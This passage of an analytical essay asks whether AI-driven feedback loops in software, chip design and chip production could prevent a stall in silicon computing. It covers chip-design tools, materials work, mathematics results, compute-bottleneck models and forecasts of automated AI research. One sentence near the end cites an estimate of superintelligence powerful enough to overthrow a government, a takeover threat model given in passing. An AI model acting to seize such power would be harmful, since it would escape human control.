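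### Three feedback loops

Better AI could lead to still better AI in three ways. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next systems better at finding algorithms. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip designs and the sciences behind them, and the better chips run more AI. In the production loop, AI and robots build more factories, power plants and data centres, which make and run the chips for still more AI and robots.

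The loops differ most in how long one cycle takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. If each cycle doubled AI's output, a three-month loop would double it 20 times in five years, while a five-year loop would double it once. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

| Loop | What one trip involves | Rough time today |
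|---|---|---|
| Software | Testing a new algorithm and training a model with it | Weeks to a year |
| Chip technology, same manufacturing process | Designing, making, testing and installing a chip | 2 to 4 years |
| Chip technology, new kind of transistor | Laboratory research, new equipment and reliable mass production | 10 years or more |
| Production | Building and equipping a chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

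The production loop needs no new science, so it could keep adding to installed compute even if chip technology had stalled. But it is slow. At its pace in the decade to 2023, TSMC's wafer capacity doubles only about every nine years, and suppliers of factory machines, such as ASML, would have to expand too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that advanced AI would probably lead to explosive industrial growth, but robots are not yet capable enough for that. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI in 2027 to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

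### AI in chip design

AI has made the most visible progress in chip design, where engineers can test most ideas by simulation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to propose and test changes to programs, improved circuits for production chips in 2025.

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, which runs AI models but does not train them, suggests a larger effect. OpenAI says that the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, and that its models sped up the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says a high-performance chip usually takes two to three years. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), whom OpenAI invited to test Jalapeño, count about 16 months because they start from mid-2024, when OpenAI hired the team.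 They rate the chip as industry-leading, which is rare for a company's first chip.

Neither count measures how much time AI saved. The chip maker Broadcom contributed its experience with connections and other parts, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). A single-purpose chip is also usually easier to design than a general-purpose one.

The work also continues after tape-out. On the 16-month count, tape-out came in late 2025. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had begun testing the chip and planned to use it for customers later in the year. If the whole project takes about 28 months, even an AI that could design a chip instantly would make it at most about 2.3 times as fast, because about 12 of those months come after the design is finished.

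More ambitious designs exist only in simulation. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) reports that a processor called Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor that carries out its instructions strictly in order. On the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for Frostbite, it did 3.83 times as much. If the smaller gain holds in a physical chip, it would equal about five years of progress in energy efficiency at the slower historical rate.

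Chip companies are making AI part of ordinary design work. Nvidia uses AI agents to speed up its own designs, according to *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys planned to make seven specialised design agents generally available by the end of 2026.

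All these projects make better use of the transistors that factories can already make. They could extend the gains from specialised circuits that have kept AI chips improving, but they do not shrink SRAM cells or lower the thermal voltage.

### Materials, lithography and device physics

AI can now propose new materials much faster than people can make or manufacture them. In January 2025 Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a system that proposes crystals with requested properties. They asked for a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made one of the proposed crystals and measured 169. This was a success, but a material used in chips must also have the right electrical properties, survive hundreds of later manufacturing steps, form an even film across a whole wafer and not contaminate the layers around it.

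Chipmakers already use computation to improve lithography. Light blurs as it passes the edges of a pattern, so engineers calculate a distorted mask that prints the right shape. In 2024, Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho, Nvidia's software for this calculation, into production. The software is faster mostly because it runs on GPUs, and Nvidia said that AI roughly doubled the speed again. Faster calculation gives engineers better masks sooner, but it doesn't improve the lithography machines.

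AI could partly remove the obstacles in device physics. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons in a transistor, but solving them exactly for many atoms takes far too much computation. AI models trained on smaller exact calculations give good approximations for larger structures, so researchers can reject many bad designs without making them. Simulation helps less with defects and contamination, which depend on what happens in a particular machine.

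Suppose a problem takes 20 experiments in a row, each with a month of thought and three months of making and testing wafers, for a total of 80 months. If AI eliminated the thinking time, the work would still take 60 months. If AI also chose the experiments so well that ten were enough, the work would take 30 months, so better judgment could save more time than faster thinking. Running many experiments at once would help too, but it would require paying for extra equipment and wafers.

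Genewein and colleagues also expect experiments to limit how fast AI can improve its own hardware. AI may propose new physical laws at digital speed, they write, but testing those laws still requires waiting for chemical reactions and for matter to move.

### Mathematics and the sciences that need experiments

Mathematics needs no such experiments, and AI has advanced quickly there. In 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). The AI proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October OpenAI also released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once. Retraction Watch and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that an unreleased model had solved or made progress on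 372 of about 4,000 problems it was given.

That is a success rate of about 9%, which is excellent when a failed attempt uses only some computation and software can check many of the proofs. It would be much less useful for finding a new photoresist, if each failure used up a wafer and weeks of work. Computing has many problems of the first kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that AI will speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

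The results in mathematics nevertheless weaken one reason to expect a stall, which is that good ideas are getting harder to find. AI can now search for ideas on a scale that no group of people could. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the 18-fold growth in chip research between 1971 and 2014 in about 15 months by running more artificial researchers at the same cost.

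But the ideas equation gives absurd results if we treat those artificial researchers as a full replacement for human research. Each past doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistor counts. If effort grew tenfold a year, transistor counts would eventually grow 100,000-fold a year, and within a year each transistor on a flat chip would have to be smaller than an atom. The equation was fitted to decades in which thinking and experiments grew together, so we can't use it to predict what happens when thinking becomes abundant and experiments don't.

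Some scientific problems may also need concepts that nobody has yet. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible "abstraction barrier" that would stop systems trained on human concepts from forming fundamentally new ones. They doubt that a modern language model trained only on science from before Newton could work out general relativity.

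This barrier would matter less for most of the next steps in hardware. EUV lithography, for example, came late mostly because of engineering problems. But a switch based on an entirely different principle might need more original ideas.

### Why a better exponent does not make a faster chip

In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips spend most of their time on, is exactly 9/4 (Maier 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*). The ordinary method multiplies two n × n matrices in about n³ steps. Mathematicians had previously brought the exponent down to about 2.37. The best possible method takes about n^2.25 steps for very large matrices.

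For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, n³ is 512 times as large as n^2.25. But the exponent shows only how the work grows with the size of the matrix, not the constant factor that multiplies it. A method that takes c × n^2.25 steps needs fewer steps than the ordinary one only when n^0.75 is greater than c. With c = 1,000, that happens above 10,000 rows, a size that AI programs use. With c = 1 million, it happens above 100 million rows, and a single matrix that large would fill the memory of about 250,000 H100 chips. Programmers never used earlier record-setting methods because the constants were too large.

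Even a practical version would reduce only the number of operations a program needs, as other software improvements do, and leave the chip's speed and energy use per operation unchanged. The saving might also be smaller than the count suggests, because such methods usually replace multiplications with extra additions and more movement of data, which is already a bottleneck, and because tensor cores are designed for the ordinary method. The proof also rules out any future method with an exponent below 9/4.

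### Can software improve rapidly without more hardware?

The software loop could make up for a stall in hardware. The main objection is that testing new algorithms takes compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Davidson starts with a formula that economists use for production:

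Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at today's level. The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, Y can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ), however many AI researchers there are. If ρ is zero, Y has no upper limit.

| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
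|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times today's | none |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. One estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4. If that value applied to software, progress could reach at most six times its present speed. Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that a software explosion would not last long.

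Davidson thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in the economic estimates, most likely between −0.2 and 0. Those estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise production to use more of whatever is plentiful. AI researchers could stop failing experiments early, design better ones, or test ideas on small models. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability.

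A sceptic can reply that small experiments are not enough. Forethought's James Tillman and Davidson discuss this problem in *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Some breakthroughs, including the transformer design behind today's language models, show their advantage only at large scale. Researchers who run only small experiments might reject the next one because it looks no better than existing methods.

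Davidson's 2025 answer is that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though experiments close in size to the largest training runs became much rarer, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. This answer works only if useful experiments must grow along with the largest runs. If a method starts to help at some fixed size, then growing compute brought more such methods within reach every year, and past progress is a poor guide to what would happen once compute stopped growing.

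Davidson cautiously estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottlenecks, software alone brings the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical, and calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. A weaker loop would still help. The recent acceleration at Anthropic, for example, doesn't require a self-sustaining one.

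### How soon could AI do the research?

Forecasters changed their minds quickly in late 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but on 13 November he said that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He now expects that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best experts in every field.

Patel mainly argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already does well. Progress often comes from persistence and from combining known ideas, and researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient without a theory of why it does. Unlike mathematicians, who want to understand a result, AI companies mostly want a method that works. Patel also cites signs that companies already rely on AI for research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the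 company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

One critic objected that defining a good measure of progress is most of the work. Patel replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. This reply defends the claim about AI research better than the claim about every other field. A plasma physicist also has a clear measure, the power of the light source, but has to build the source to measure its power.

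Erdil, who helped to estimate the efficiency limit of silicon chips, expects a much longer wait. In a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a 10% to 20% chance (about 20% in Patel's introduction) that software improvements alone would set off an explosion of progress within three years. He saw too little evidence that the feedback would continue through many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the chance of an explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows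 down.

The central estimate is that silicon's energy efficiency will level off between 2034 and 2043. A new kind of transistor has usually taken ten years or more to go from laboratory to factory. If AI matches the best device physicists by 2030 and halves that time, a successor found then could arrive around 2035, early enough to prevent most of a stall. If AI reaches that level only in 2040, a successor would arrive around 2045, after silicon had levelled off. AI would still help before then, because it can speed up parts of the work long before it can do all of it.

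### Which steps of the argument survive

AI most weakens step 3, the claim that the supporting sciences are not guaranteed to deliver their results in time. It could cut the delay from years to weeks when the missing result is a design, a proof or a calculation. Developing a light source that has to run for months without failing would still require experiments, though AI may reduce their number.

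Step 2 still holds, because a chip needs mirrors, photoresists and insulators that work, whether people or AI systems invent them. If AI makes software and design much faster, the slow physical steps will take up a larger share of the time, and hardware will depend on them even more.

AI itself needs compute, which further complicates step 4. A stall in computing power would slow the improvement of the AI systems that might end the stall. But the chips already installed would keep running, and their owners could use more of them for research in physics and materials science. They would have a strong reason to do so if the lack of that research were the only obstacle to better chips.
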